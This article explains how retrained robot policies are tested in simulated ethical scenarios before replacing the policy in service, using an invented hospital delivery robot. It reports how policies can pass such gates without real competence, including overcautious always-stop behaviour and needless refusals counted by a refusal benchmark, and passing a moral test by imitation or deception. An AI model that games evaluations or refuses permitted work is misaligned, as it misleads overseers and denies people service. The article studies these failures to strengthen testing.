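# Testing retrained robot policies in simulated ethical scenarios: coverage, sample size and what a pass shows about deployed safety

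## What is an adoption gate for a retrained robot policy?

An adoption gate is a test that a robot's retrained control program must pass before it replaces the program now in service. The people responsible for the robot write down a pass rule, run the new program through a set of situations, usually in a simulator, and keep the old program if the new one fails. Software companies have long used similar tests to decide whether to ship new releases. The problem is harder for robots that learn, because nobody can tell what a learned program will do by reading it, and because its mistakes can injure someone. Besides checking for collisions and dropped objects, a gate can test conduct that people judge in ethical terms, such as how the robot behaves near people, whom it serves when it cannot serve everyone, and whether it obeys the law when breaking it would be quicker.

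Roboticists call the learned program a policy. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026), a roadmap for the field, describes an action policy as a mapping from an instruction and an observation to action targets. The instruction might be to take a tray to a certain ward. The observation is the current readings from the cameras and the joint and force sensors, and the action target might be a wheel speed or a gripper position. In current robots the policy is usually a neural network, and retraining it changes its weights, the very large set of numbers that its behaviour depends on.

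### Why retraining voids earlier test results

Most robots keep the same policy after they leave the laboratory, even though nearly everything around it changes. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, lists four sources of drift: the robot's surroundings, its body as parts wear and sensors shift, the knowledge built into its models, and the range of skills its users want.

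Retraining uses new data, human corrections and reinforcement learning, often together. The new data are mostly the robot's own logs, from which engineers or other programs pick the attempts worth imitating. For human corrections, an operator takes over when the robot is going wrong, and training then adjusts the policy towards what the operator did. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. HIL-SERL, one of the systems in the survey, starts a reinforcement learner on 20 to 30 demonstrations and adds an operator's corrections as it practises. Its robot arms reached 100% success on dexterous tasks within 1 to 2.5 hours of real-world training. Without the corrections, success dropped to 49%, even with ten times as many demonstrations. Another system, TTT-Parkour, scans unfamiliar terrain, rebuilds it in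 simulation and retrains a humanoid on it in under ten minutes. Retraining this fast could give a robot's owner a new policy every day.

A policy's behaviours share the same weights, so training that fixes one behaviour can weaken or erase others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Nguyen and colleagues treat it as a safety problem as well as a learning problem, because an update can raise average performance while removing a rarely used behaviour that is critical for safety. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on instead, which reduces forgetting but isn't guaranteed to prevent it. SkillsCrafter, whose add-ons are designed not to overwrite one another, still showed 16.0% forgetting across 18 manipulation skills, compared with 20.8% for the strongest competing method.

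*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence that a retrained policy can be worse than the old one. Its system, ROBO-COP, retrains a robot arm's policy on the robot's own working experience and checks each new version against the current one. Over ten simulated tasks, the check rejected 5 of 12 new versions. A comparison system that retrained on a fixed schedule and deployed every result reached 65.8% success on fresh test cases, barely above the 64.8% of a system that never retrained. ROBO-COP reached 73.8%. On one task with a physical arm, a forced update without any check reduced success from 40% to 20%. With 20 trials per task, that is a drop from eight successes to four, which is weak evidence by itself but consistent with the simulations. All of these tasks involved moving objects such as cups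 and fruit, and the study did not measure whether a robot forgot to give way to a person. But the damage occurs because the policy's behaviours share the same weights, and there is no obvious reason why retraining would harm grasping but not courtesy or obeying the law.

An engineer who updates ordinary software can compare the old and new versions line by line and retest whatever the change affects. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, point out that a retrained skill comes with no such record of changes, and that a loss in performance may appear only after deployment. A test result therefore applies only to the exact weights tested, which is why Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, makes a policy's recorded quality expire whenever the policy changes.

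### Proposals to test before adoption

Nguyen and colleagues build their account of safety around a check of this kind. They separate a fast loop, in which the robot acts with a fixed policy, from a slow loop of hours to months, in which its experience produces a proposed update. The update then has to get past four checks in sequence:

- a limit on how far any one update may move the robot from its present state;
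- a trial in a physics simulator or in a world model, which is a learned predictor of what an action will lead to;
- a check that the robot has lost none of a protected set of safety-critical skills;
- a check that its goals still match what its operator intends.

People can pause the process or roll it back at any point. The robot keeps a validated base policy and runs only updates that are limited in size and have passed the gate. What happens in service then informs the next round of monitoring and retraining.

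Much of this is still a proposal. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that enforces the check on protected skills, and they found no benchmark made for robots that improve themselves. They add that existing safety standards are written for machines whose behaviour doesn't change after certification. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey of machines that act in the physical world, also places validation in simulated and real conditions before deployment, and monitoring and adaptation after it.

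### The gate step by step

The policy awaiting a decision is the candidate, and the one in service is the incumbent. The team sets the pass rule before anyone tests the candidate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, defines a promotion gate as a fixed set of conditions, registered in advance, that a saved version must meet. Its reason is that a tired team that picks its criteria after seeing the results will tend to ship whatever looks good on the chart.

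Next the team freezes the candidate's weights and records everything else that shapes its behaviour. *Physical AI* (2026) treats the whole compatible configuration as the thing to validate, including each robot's camera, tool and force-sensor calibration, and warns that a better average across a fleet can hide worse performance on one version of the gripper. The software around the policy also affects behaviour. In ROBO-COP, a language-model program decides when to call the policy and keeps notes from experience, for instance that scripted motion is the safer way to grasp a certain block. After an update, those notes still describe the old policy. If the gate tests the new weights with the wrong notes, or with none, its results apply to a configuration that won't be deployed.

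Then the candidate runs through the batch, which is the set of scenarios used for this decision. A scenario specifies a place, the people in it, the robot's task and the events. A trial is one run of a scenario with one set of random values, such as how fast a person walks or how noisy a sensor is. The simulator computes what the robot's sensors would register, passes that to the policy, moves the simulated robot as the policy commands, and repeats this many times a second. ROBO-COP tries its candidates on the job rather than in simulation, with the incumbent ready to take over. That is tolerable when a failure means a dropped cup, but the first trials should be in simulation when a failure means a patient falling.

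An oracle, which may be a written rule, a trained model or a panel of people, decides whether each trial contained a violation. A violation is a trial in which the robot does what the pass rule forbids or omits what the rule requires. Omissions are easy to leave out, but without them a robot that stands still gets a perfect score because it never enters a forbidden zone. Qin and colleagues counted only forbidden acts when they tested a safety filter that screened every action of a simulated robot arm. The filter removed 98 to 100% of these violations on five of six tasks, largely by discarding the arm's entire action on most steps, and the arm completed none of the six tasks.

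With the violations counted, the team compares the result with the pass rule. An absolute rule sets a ceiling, such as no violations at all. A relative rule asks whether the candidate is at least nearly as good as the incumbent, and ROBO-COP's rule includes two conditions of this type:

$$\text{succ}(W) \ge b - \delta_{\text{task}}, \qquad r_c(s) \ge r_{\text{inc}}(s) - \delta_{\text{skill}}$$

Here succ(*W*) is the candidate's task success rate over its *W* test trials, and *b* is the incumbent's recent rate. For each skill *s* that an earlier update added and that the tests exercised often enough to judge, *r*<sub>c</sub> and *r*<sub>inc</sub> are the rates at which the candidate and the incumbent complete it. The two δ terms are the largest losses the designers will tolerate. The second condition guards against forgetting, since a candidate cannot make up for a lost skill by doing better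 elsewhere. A relative rule can miss harm to people. If the incumbent already brushes past patients too closely, a candidate that does the same will pass.

Gates also reject good candidates. Qin and colleagues ran the candidate and the incumbent through 30 fresh simulated episodes each and promoted the candidate if its average reward stayed within 10% of the incumbent's. The gate stopped all twelve versions they had deliberately damaged, but this is weak evidence of its sensitivity because they had made the damage large enough to be nearly certain of detection. It also rejected 22.5% of the versions they had not damaged. Some of those may have been worse for natural reasons, so the share of rejections that were mistakes is unknown, but a team that installs a gate should expect to discard some useful training.

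In the last step, a pass puts the candidate into service, and a failure leaves the incumbent in place. Some results need human review, for example when the simulator crashed halfway or the panel split evenly. *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for managing successive versions of robot policies, recommends one of four routes (deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data), and an operator must confirm any deployment or rollback. Reviewers can also bypass the gate by blaming every inconvenient failure on the scenario, so the pass rule should state beforehand which results go to review.

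### An invented example: a hospital delivery robot

In an invented example, a robot carries medicines, blood samples and linen between hospital wards. Nurses have complained that it hesitates at corridor crossings, so its operator has retrained the policy on several months of logs and staff corrections, and the robot now moves more briskly in tests. Before the new policy goes into service, it must complete 600 simulated trials, 200 from each of three scenario families, with zero violations. If there is even one violation, the old policy stays in place.

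In the first family of scenarios, people get in the robot's way. In one, a patient pushing a drip stand steps out of a side room into the corridor, a short distance ahead of the robot. To pass, the robot must slow down, stop short of the patient, and continue its delivery once the way is clear. The candidate's new briskness looks most worrying in this family.

Another 200 trials test resource allocation. Two wards urgently call for the robot at the same moment, one to fetch blood for a bleeding patient and the other to bring an antibiotic that is already due, and the robot can't do both at once. Suppose the hospital's rule is that the robot must meet the more urgent clinical need first and immediately tell the other ward that it has to wait. The robot violates this rule if it goes to the nearer ward because the trip is shorter, or if it chooses the right ward but doesn't tell the other one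 to wait.

The remaining trials test regulatory boundaries, which are limits set by law or by rules the hospital must enforce. The robot is running late to a ward, and the quickest route passes through an isolation area that infection-control rules bar it from entering. It must take a longer route, or call a member of staff if there isn't one.

These families group concerns that developers and regulators already have, but no published gate appears to use exactly these categories. Zhang and colleagues and Qin and colleagues built gates that test whether a robot arm can still perform its tasks.

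### From a pass to deployed safety

Suppose the candidate gets through all 600 trials without a violation. What the hospital then knows is that an oracle found nothing wrong in 600 simulated runs. To conclude that the robot will be safe on the wards, it has to make four inferences:

1. The oracle measures the right thing. If it checks only the distance between robot and patient, it will pass a robot that stops at a polite distance and blocks the door through which a nurse is trying to reach an emergency.
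2. The batch represents the operating conditions and is large enough. Operating conditions are the places, people, weather and tasks for which the robot has approval; standards call them the operational design domain. The batch may contain no patient who has fallen and is lying on the floor, or it may contain one and be too small to catch a mistake that the robot makes only rarely.
3. Simulation predicts the physical robot. A freshly polished floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, and the real robot then needs more room to stop.
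4. The world stays as it was tested. The hospital may turn a day room into an isolation area, or the robot's brakes may wear.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold, and the other three can't make up for it. For example, if the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, running 6,000 trials instead of 600 won't correct the error, because every trial repeats it.

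## Who or what decides whether the robot behaved ethically in a trial?

A simulator logs everything the robot does in a trial, but someone still has to decide whether the logged behaviour was a violation. Software testers call this the oracle problem. A computer can generate thousands of test cases, but every result needs a verdict. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a research roadmap, lists creating oracles among the difficult parts of testing, and notes that even tools that can expose most faults still rely on an oracle to judge the results.

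An oracle can pass forbidden behaviour or fail permitted behaviour, so anyone judging one should check for both errors. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only the sorting will pass a function that also scrambles the original, while a test that requires one particular order among equal items will fail a correct function. On a hospital ward, an oracle could similarly pass a robot that blocks a doorway or fail one that takes an unusual but harmless path around a patient.

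Everyone agrees on the right answer in a sorting task, but people often disagree about how a robot should behave around humans. To decide whether a robot behaved ethically, researchers have tried using written rules, scores built from measured events, and the judgement of the people affected.

### Written rules

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are the most developed form of written rule for robots. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how ethicists, lawyers, engineers, regulators and users can turn a broad principle into a rule that a computer can check. They look for a proxy, something the robot can detect or do that stands in for the principle. For respect for autonomy, the proxy might be the user's assent, which the robot can establish by asking. The rule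 then takes a fixed form: when a certain event happens, the robot must respond in a certain way, usually within a time limit, unless a stated exception applies.

A rule of this kind for the invented hospital robot might read:

```
when PersonInPath then StopClear within 1 second
   unless robotBlocksDoorway then ClearDoorway within 5 seconds
   unless personHoldsRobot then StandStill and CallStaff within 5 seconds
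```

Normally the robot stops short of the patient. If that would leave it in a doorway, it must move out of the way. But if the patient has grabbed the robot for balance, any movement could make the patient fall, so it must stand still and call for help. If both exceptions apply, the later one takes priority. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use the same order of priority in nine rules for a robot that coaches rehabilitation patients. When a patient stops exercising, that robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them; if it has already encouraged them, it asks how they are; and if the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues wrote these rules mainly to correct the robot while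 it runs, but they can also serve as an oracle.

A gate that uses the hospital rule runs a program that reads the log of each trial and finds every moment when a person entered the robot's path. The program works out which line of the rule applied and checks whether the robot made the required response in time. If a patient stepped out at 12.0 seconds and the robot didn't stop until 13.4, the trial contains a violation. The program should take the patient's position from the simulator, not from the robot's perception, because if the robot never detected the patient, a check based on its perception would miss the violation.

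Because the rules have an exact meaning, engineers can check them against one another before testing any robot. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives them a logical form that standard solvers can process. Calinescu and colleagues used such checks to find a conflict in the rules for ALMI, a prototype home-care robot. One rule requires ALMI to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. For the first few minutes after a fall, another rule forbids it from calling support for a person on the floor who doesn't assent. If the alarm sounds soon after such a fall, the robot cannot obey both rules. They suggest shortening the ban to one minute. If nobody had noticed the conflict, no retrained policy could have passed a gate that included this kind of scenario, and the team would probably have blamed the training. Their tools also detect sets of rules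 that are too weak to prevent a listed harm, or so strict that the robot can't do its job.

A solver can't determine whether a rule uses a good proxy for autonomy. If a confused patient on the floor mumbles "no", the rule treats the withheld assent as an exercise of autonomy. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* therefore still calls for an ethical review of the whole system.

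### Scores built from measured events

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a graded measure of how ready a machine is, whereas a rule gives only a yes or a no. It breaks five principles for military AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) down into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, and finally 135 observables that a computer can measure. An observable is a single pass-or-fail check on the simulation log, such as whether a drone detected a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames in which the vehicle was in view.

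Each observable also has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on the simulation's settings. For vehicle detection, the settings are time of day, rain, fog and altitude, and the easiest of the four determines the difficulty. A flight in thick fog but almost no rain therefore counts as easy. This rule is meant to avoid giving a machine credit for more than it has shown. In this example, the "ethical difficulty" that Diller and colleagues describe is mostly how hard it is to see.

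Diller and colleagues tried the method on a simulated drone that had to find and report military assets such as a mobile radar. They made 215 configurations at 12 levels of difficulty by varying the approach direction, the degree of concealment, and the number and distance of civilians. The drone recognised objects well and usually accomplished its mission, so an oracle that checked only mission success would have passed it. But it was poor at refraining from marking targets near bystanders, even in easy configurations, and Diller and colleagues conclude that it should not operate where civilians are likely to be present.

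REBAR reports two numbers for each attribute, and a gate that reads only one of them can go badly wrong. The score is the lowest difficulty among the observables that the machine achieved. Failed observables drop out of the score and reduce a second number, the confidence. Diller and colleagues give an example with three observables:

| | Easy item (difficulty 30) | Medium item (50) | Hard item (80) | Attribute's score | Confidence |
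|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | achieved | achieved | achieved | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | failed | achieved | achieved | 50 | 66% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

In the second run, the machine's score rose from 30 to 50 even though it did worse, because it failed the item that had held its score down. Suppose one candidate always achieves all three items and another always fails the easy one. The better candidate averages 30 and the worse one 50. If the easy item is stopping for a patient in plain view, a gate that compares only scores will select the robot that runs into patients.

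The gate therefore needs a minimum confidence and must compare scores only among candidates that reach it. But confidence weights every observable equally, so with 50 observables, a candidate that hits a patient in every run but does everything else right has a confidence of 98%. Acts that good performance elsewhere could not excuse need a separate pass condition.

REBAR's general formula for confidence also gives a different result from the example. The example's 66% comes from counting observables, two of which were achieved out of three. The general formula counts the items one level below the attribute, which are behaviours. The easy and hard observables belong to one behaviour and the medium observable to another, so both behaviours still have a score after the failure. Read literally, the formula gives a confidence of 100%, which doesn't reflect the failure. A team that adopts the method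 should count observables at every level.

Somebody also had to decide that half of the camera frames is enough, and how much rain is equivalent to a given amount of fog. Diller and colleagues let users adjust these tables, and admit that breaking down the principles takes a lot of work from people who know both robotics and the field of use. The numbers are repeatable once those choices are made, but the choices depend on judgement as much as the wording of a SLEEC rule does.

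### Judgements by stakeholders

Some questions, such as whether a robot divides its time fairly among wards, have no threshold to look up. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for such cases that learns a stakeholder's preferences and uses them to choose further tests.

The method uses two Gaussian processes, statistical models that can learn from few examples and that measure the uncertainty of each prediction. The outcome model predicts a scenario's measurable outcomes, such as cost or fire damage. The preference model predicts how much a stakeholder would favour those outcomes. Few people can put a number on fairness, so the preference model learns from comparisons in which a judge sees the measured outcomes of two scenarios and picks one. Human judges are slow and expensive, so the experiments used GPT-4o, a language model, prompted with a description of the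 stakeholder's priorities.

To choose the next test, the method looks for the scenario *x* with the highest value of *V*, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$V(x) = I(g_x; y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\, I(h_y; z) + h_y \,\big]$$

Here *g* is the outcome model, *y* the measured outcome, *h* the preference model and *z* the stakeholder's judgement. *I* measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The term with *g* and *y* is therefore large when the test would give a lot of information about the outcome model, and the term with *h* and *z* is large when it would give a lot about the preference model. The last term is the predicted preference. Without it, the search would select scenarios only because they are unfamiliar.

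Parashar and colleagues tested this method on a power grid, a firefighting drone and a route planner. They report that it found up to twice as many of the best test cases as competing methods and covered 1.25 times as much of the scenario space. Its advantage was greatest when a scenario had many adjustable settings. On a small grid, a simpler model that did not use the measured outcomes also did fairly well.

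The researchers, however, defined the "best" test cases with a scoring function they had written to match their own prompts. No human subjects took part. Changing the language model, its randomness or the wording of the prompt made little difference (average scores ranged from 5.23 to 5.4), so the model's judgments are consistent, but they may still differ from those of the people it stands in for. The closest check against real people used records of travellers between Sydney and Melbourne. The language model was given 12 of these records as examples and then picked out profiles likely to choose air travel. The average waiting time in those profiles was nearly twice that of the real air travellers, and the average income was about 50% higher. Parashar and colleagues attribute these differences to their simulator. They may be right, but there is still little human data to support using the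 language model in place of people.

SEED-SET also doesn't produce a pass or a fail. The firefighting study prompted the language model to prefer scenarios with more chemical damage and a greater risk of spreading fire, because the aim was to find hard tests. To use the method as an oracle, a team would have to ask which outcome is more acceptable. The answer would show only that one outcome is better than the other, and both might be bad. To address this, the team could include a reference outcome that the hospital has already accepted as barely tolerable, and count a violation whenever the judge ranks a trial below it.

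The method makes several assumptions that may not hold for a retrained robot. It requires a fixed policy, which it has during a single gate decision because the candidate's weights are frozen. After the next retraining, the outcome model has to be learned again from scratch, though the preference model could perhaps be reused because the policy is not one of its inputs. The team must also know the whole space of scenarios and every relevant measure in advance. If nobody records how much noise the robot makes at night, the team can't learn that patients mind it, however many comparisons it collects. Finally, the method assumes that stakeholders answer honestly and that their preferences stay the same, but staff who used to complain about slow deliveries may well want a slower robot after an accident on the ward.

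### How a bad policy can pass

With any of these oracles, a policy can pass without having learned anything that matters. The plainest case is in *The Ethical Decision Head*, where Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose whether a car should hold its course, swerve left or swerve right when braking can no longer prevent a collision. Under the rule they call Kantian, holding course is a duty whatever the consequences, so it was the correct answer in all 200 scenarios. A program that ignored its input and always held course would have a perfect score. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this, and present their program's success under this rule only as a check that the training software worked.

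Their utilitarian rule, which selects whatever injures the fewest pedestrians, gave more varied answers, choosing a swerve to the left in 100 scenarios, holding course in 60 and a swerve to the right in 40. A program that always swerved left would therefore score 50% without telling the scenarios apart. The program they trained on human preferences reached 42.5% on its test scenarios and never swerved left. Before setting a pass mark, a team should find out what a program would score by always giving the most common answer.

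A robot that always stops passes any test that counts only harm. Retraining can push a policy in this direction, because corrections from nervous staff mostly teach it to hold back. An easy precaution is to run a few deliberately useless policies on the batch before testing the candidate, such as one that always stops, one that never stops and one that moves at random. If any of them passes, the oracle or the batch needs fixing.

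The more thorough remedy is to score needless refusals as well as harm. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a benchmark for this, the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym. A simulated robot receives commands from a simulated person, and some of the commands are dangerous. It can comply, refuse in one of four styles, ask for clarification or propose something safer. Because the simulation contains the true risk of each command, the benchmark can label each refusal as justified or needless. It then combines two rates into one figure:

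$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

*P* is the share of the robot's refusals that were justified, and *R* is the share of commands deserving refusal that it refused. Refusing too much lowers *P*, and obeying too much lowers *R*.

A policy that always complied caused harm on 70.2% of risky commands and had an F1 of zero. A simple rule that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a threshold caused harm on 25.8%, with 10.6 refusals per episode and an F1 of 0.75. A policy trained by reinforcement learning caused harm on only 0.5%, but refused 19.2 times per episode, and its F1 was also 0.75. Because policies that behave so differently can have the same F1, a gate should set separate limits on harm and needless refusal, and require a candidate to meet both.

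Kuzmenko and Shvai did not include a policy that always refuses, though it would have been a good test of the measure. Such a policy does no harm and has a perfect *R*. If half of the commands deserved refusal, its F1 would be 0.67, which looks respectable. Overcaution shows up only when a batch contains many trials in which the robot should carry on. For the hospital robot, these are scenarios where people stand well clear of its path and it should drive past at normal speed. Stopping there for more than a few seconds would count as a violation.

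The benchmark also tracks how much the simulated person trusts the robot, but this measure is less convincing. The trust model comes from a study in which 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and based in Ukraine, rated robots in ten short written scenes. On a scale of 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.84 for robots that obeyed a dangerous request and more than 6 for robots that refused it. But every scene involved a clearly risky request, so nobody rated a robot that refused a reasonable one. In the simulation, trust decays slowly, drops after harm, and rises after safe outcomes and explained refusals. There is no penalty for needless refusals, which probably helps explain why the policy that refused 19 times per episode ended with an average trust of 0.98 out of 1.

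### When stakeholders disagree

People often disagree about who should wait for a robot's help, but rarely about whether it may knock over a patient. Suppose the robot fetches blood for a bleeding patient and so delivers an antibiotic late to another ward. The surgical team approves, the other ward objects, and the pharmacist points out that the antibiotic was already overdue. If the oracle returns a single verdict, it can match the surgical team's judgment or the other ward's, but not both.

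Parashar and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with their power grid. They gave the language model a list of four stakeholders (policymakers, the utility's operators, a community advocate and market operators) and what each cared about, and asked it to favour a fair compromise. When they removed cost from the operators' concerns and ran it again, the method settled on test cases that were much more expensive and did more for underserved areas. That is a sensible response to the change, but it means the result depended on one word in the description of one stakeholder. Whoever writes the list therefore has a lot of influence over the verdict, and a gate that reports only the compromise hides how much the stakeholders disagreed.

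In the driving study, the human raters disagreed with the utilitarian rule they were supposed to teach. Mbrice and colleagues asked two raters which of two courses of action was more ethically appropriate and trained their program on the answers. The raters tended to favour inaction or self-sacrifice over actively redirecting harm, even when redirecting it would have injured fewer people. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained directly on a reward for that rule, accuracy rose from 42.5% to a peak of 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues interpret this as the difference between ethics as philosophers define it and ethics as people live it, but with only two raters, it may equally reflect the views of those two students. Either way, the same behaviour can pass a gate based on the written rule and fail one based on the panel, so the team must decide beforehand which one counts.

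In care settings, the people most affected may be the least able to help judge the robot. Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues (2023) studied assistive technology for people with dementia. In *AI-Assisted Ethics?*, they note that those involved differ in their roles, their cognitive capacities and how they rank values such as privacy and safety. A person with dementia may change their preferences without being able to say so clearly. A panel of only nurses and relatives would leave out that person's view.

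A gate can't resolve disputes about whether the robot behaved ethically, but it can keep them visible. Where the hospital has settled a question, for example by ruling that the more urgent clinical need comes first, the oracle can apply that rule. Where it hasn't, the gate can still test what nearly everyone accepts, such as that the robot must tell the other ward to expect a delay. For the remaining trials, the team can record each group's verdict separately and send the split cases to human review. If every trial that someone objected to counted as a violation, no candidate could pass, while a majority vote would let three busy wards outvote a small one every time.

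### Fixed rules or elicited preferences?

Schicktanz and colleagues describe an older debate about how to build moral machines that also applies to testing them. Top-down approaches derive specific instructions from general principles, while bottom-up approaches learn from many judged cases.

The main argument for using fixed rules in a gate is accountability. Anyone can read the rule, the same log always gets the same verdict, and a developer can't improve a candidate's chances by choosing friendlier judges. The team can also compare this month's candidate with last month's, which is difficult if a panel has changed its mind in between. But rules cover only what their writers anticipated. Under the hospital's rule about people in the robot's path, a robot would pass if it stopped correctly and then played a loud warning beside a sleeping patient.

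People who watch the trial would notice the noise at once, which is the best argument for asking them to judge it. They can also weigh considerations that nobody has written down. Parashar and colleagues add that guidelines alone are usually too vague to test against, and that ethical evaluation needs both measured outcomes and stakeholders' concerns. But asking people is expensive, the panels used so far have been small and unrepresentative, and researchers may be tempted to replace people with a language model whose agreement with them is uncertain.

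Schicktanz and colleagues also report a proposal for a hybrid that combines a few fixed rules, such as never harming a person, with learned preferences for matters that vary between users. A similar combination suits a gate. Written rules should decide what counts as a violation, because a pass must mean the same thing after every retraining. Stakeholders should help write those rules and regularly watch a sample of the trials that passed. If they object to something the rules allow, a new rule should be added for the next gate, and the verdict on the current candidate should go to human review.

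### Can passing a set of cases show moral competence?

A more basic objection is to judging conduct by cases at all. In a moral Turing test, named after Alan Turing's proposed test of machine intelligence, a judge compares a machine's responses to moral questions with a human's, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that this is not enough for an ethical evaluation because it rewards imitation, so a machine could pass by deception or with poor reasoning behind its answers. They want verification instead, in which designers build the system so that its decisions explicitly represent the norms it follows, and evaluators check those decisions directly.

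An adoption gate has an advantage over a moral Turing test because its oracle checks whether the robot meets a stated requirement, not whether it resembles a person. The gate also doesn't have to establish that the robot understands anything. Schicktanz and colleagues distinguish a moral machine, which acts according to given norms, from an ethical machine, which could also question and revise them. A hospital needs only a moral machine to deliver linen.

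The objection still matters, because a policy that behaves correctly for the wrong reason may not do so in new situations. A policy might stop for patients with drip stands because it has learned to avoid shiny poles. It would pass every scenario that includes a drip stand and fail to stop for a patient without one. The driving examiner can assume that a learner who brakes for a child does so because of the child, but evaluators can't make that assumption about a neural network.

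Verification would address this, but it isn't available for these policies, which are networks whose weights don't represent norms in any form an evaluator can read. Taken strictly, Arnold and Scheutz's standard would rule out learned policies in any role with ethical stakes. Some would accept that conclusion. A less drastic response is to put the norms in a separate layer of explicit rules that evaluators can verify, and let the learned policy act only within those rules. But that layer depends on the robot's perception, which evaluators can't verify in the same way.

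The team can also get some evidence about what causes the robot's behavior by varying scenarios one feature at a time. In REBAR's demonstration, Diller and colleagues ran the drone twice, changing only which target had priority, and it searched in a different order. The hospital can do the same with its two wards by swapping which patient is bleeding while keeping the distances, corridors and wording of the calls the same. If the robot goes to the same ward both times, it was not responding to clinical need, even if it chose correctly in one trial.

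## Which scenarios belong in the batch, and when is coverage sufficient?

An oracle can judge only what happens in the trials, so a policy can pass even if it behaves badly in a situation the batch leaves out. Coverage is the usual measure of how much a batch leaves out. It compares the batch with a stated list of situations, rules or behaviours, so readers need to know what was on the list to interpret a figure such as "90% coverage".

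### Where scenarios come from

Suppose the hospital robot has approval to work in corridors and lifts, by day and night, among patients, staff and visitors. The team can vary each of these conditions. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes how engineers turn such a description into a test. They start from a sentence, such as "a patient steps out of a side room", and give every quantity in it a range, perhaps 0.5 to 4 metres for the distance to the robot and 0.2 to 1.5 metres per second for the walking speed. Picking one value from each range produces a concrete scenario that a simulator can run.

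The team needs a hazard analysis as well as a description of where the robot works, because the description doesn't show what could go wrong there. A hazard analysis starts from a harm and works backwards to its causes. A patient might fall because the robot hit them, startled them, blocked the handrail, or moved while they were leaning on it. Hodge and colleagues explain that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires developers to look for triggering conditions, which are specific circumstances that expose a weakness in the system and lead to a hazardous event. These are often combinations of circumstances. For example, an obstacle may be harmless unless other obstacles stand in particular places.

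Testers can derive scenarios almost mechanically from written rules. The hospital's rule for a person in the robot's path has two exceptions, so it needs at least four scenarios: one with neither exception, one with each exception alone, and one with both. A numerical limit needs scenarios just inside it, exactly on it and just beyond it.

Where no rule exists, the team can still generate cases systematically. *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making* (Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, 2023) proposes templates that formalise the main ethical theories, which a team can fill in to produce tests. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) generates driving scenarios from moral metamorphic relations. A metamorphic relation specifies how a decision should respond to a change in the scenario, so the tester doesn't need to know the right decision in either version. For the hospital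 robot, one relation might be that a ward must never move down the queue when its need becomes more urgent.

Incident logs add scenarios that nobody thought of. They should include near misses, complaints and moments when staff took over, because injuries are too rare to fill a batch. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) compares logged driving scenes of about ten seconds with a fixed list of 95 types of conflict, taken from a study of ordinary drivers, to find which conflicts the logs lack. A hospital could do the same by hand with a much shorter list. But its logs only record what happened around the incumbent. People who had time to step aside for a hesitant incumbent may not have time with a faster candidate, so the candidate may create situations that the logs don't contain.

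### What to vary in each family

| Family | Factors to vary | Cases that are easy to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Humans present | The person's distance, speed, age and visibility | A running child; a patient on the floor; a wheelchair user hidden by a linen cart |
| Resource allocation | How scarce the robot's time is, how urgent each need is, who is asking | Two equal claims; a false alarm; a more urgent call after the robot has set off |
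| Regulatory boundaries | The distance to the limit, how clear the sign is, whether rules conflict | A half-covered sign; a limit that has moved since the robot received its map |

A robot should not put a senior doctor's request ahead of a junior nurse's when the clinical need is the same. The only way to check this is to vary who asks while holding the urgency constant. If senior doctors make all the urgent calls in the batch, a robot that obeys rank will look as if it responds to need.

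Some scenarios should combine families. Suppose a bleeding patient needs blood, the permitted route runs through a waiting room where a child is playing, and the shortcut runs through the isolation area. The candidate may have learned during retraining to hurry when its cargo is urgent. If the trials with people on its route only ever have it carrying linen, and it carries urgent blood only on empty routes, it can pass both families and still drive too fast past the child. The pass rule must specify beforehand which requirement takes priority in a combined scenario, or the batch may contain trials that no policy could pass.

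### Situations, requirements and behaviours

*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) distinguishes several measures of coverage. Situation coverage counts how many of the possible arrangements of place, people and conditions the tests include. Requirement coverage compares the tests with the criteria the system has to meet. Behaviour coverage concerns the range of things the robot and the people around it do during the tests.

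A batch can score high on one coverage measure and low on another. Two hundred scenarios with different corridors, patients and lighting would give high situation coverage. But if the right response in all of them is to stop and wait, behaviour coverage would be low, because the robot never has to back out of a doorway or call for help. Requirement coverage would also be low, because neither exception to the rule ever applies.

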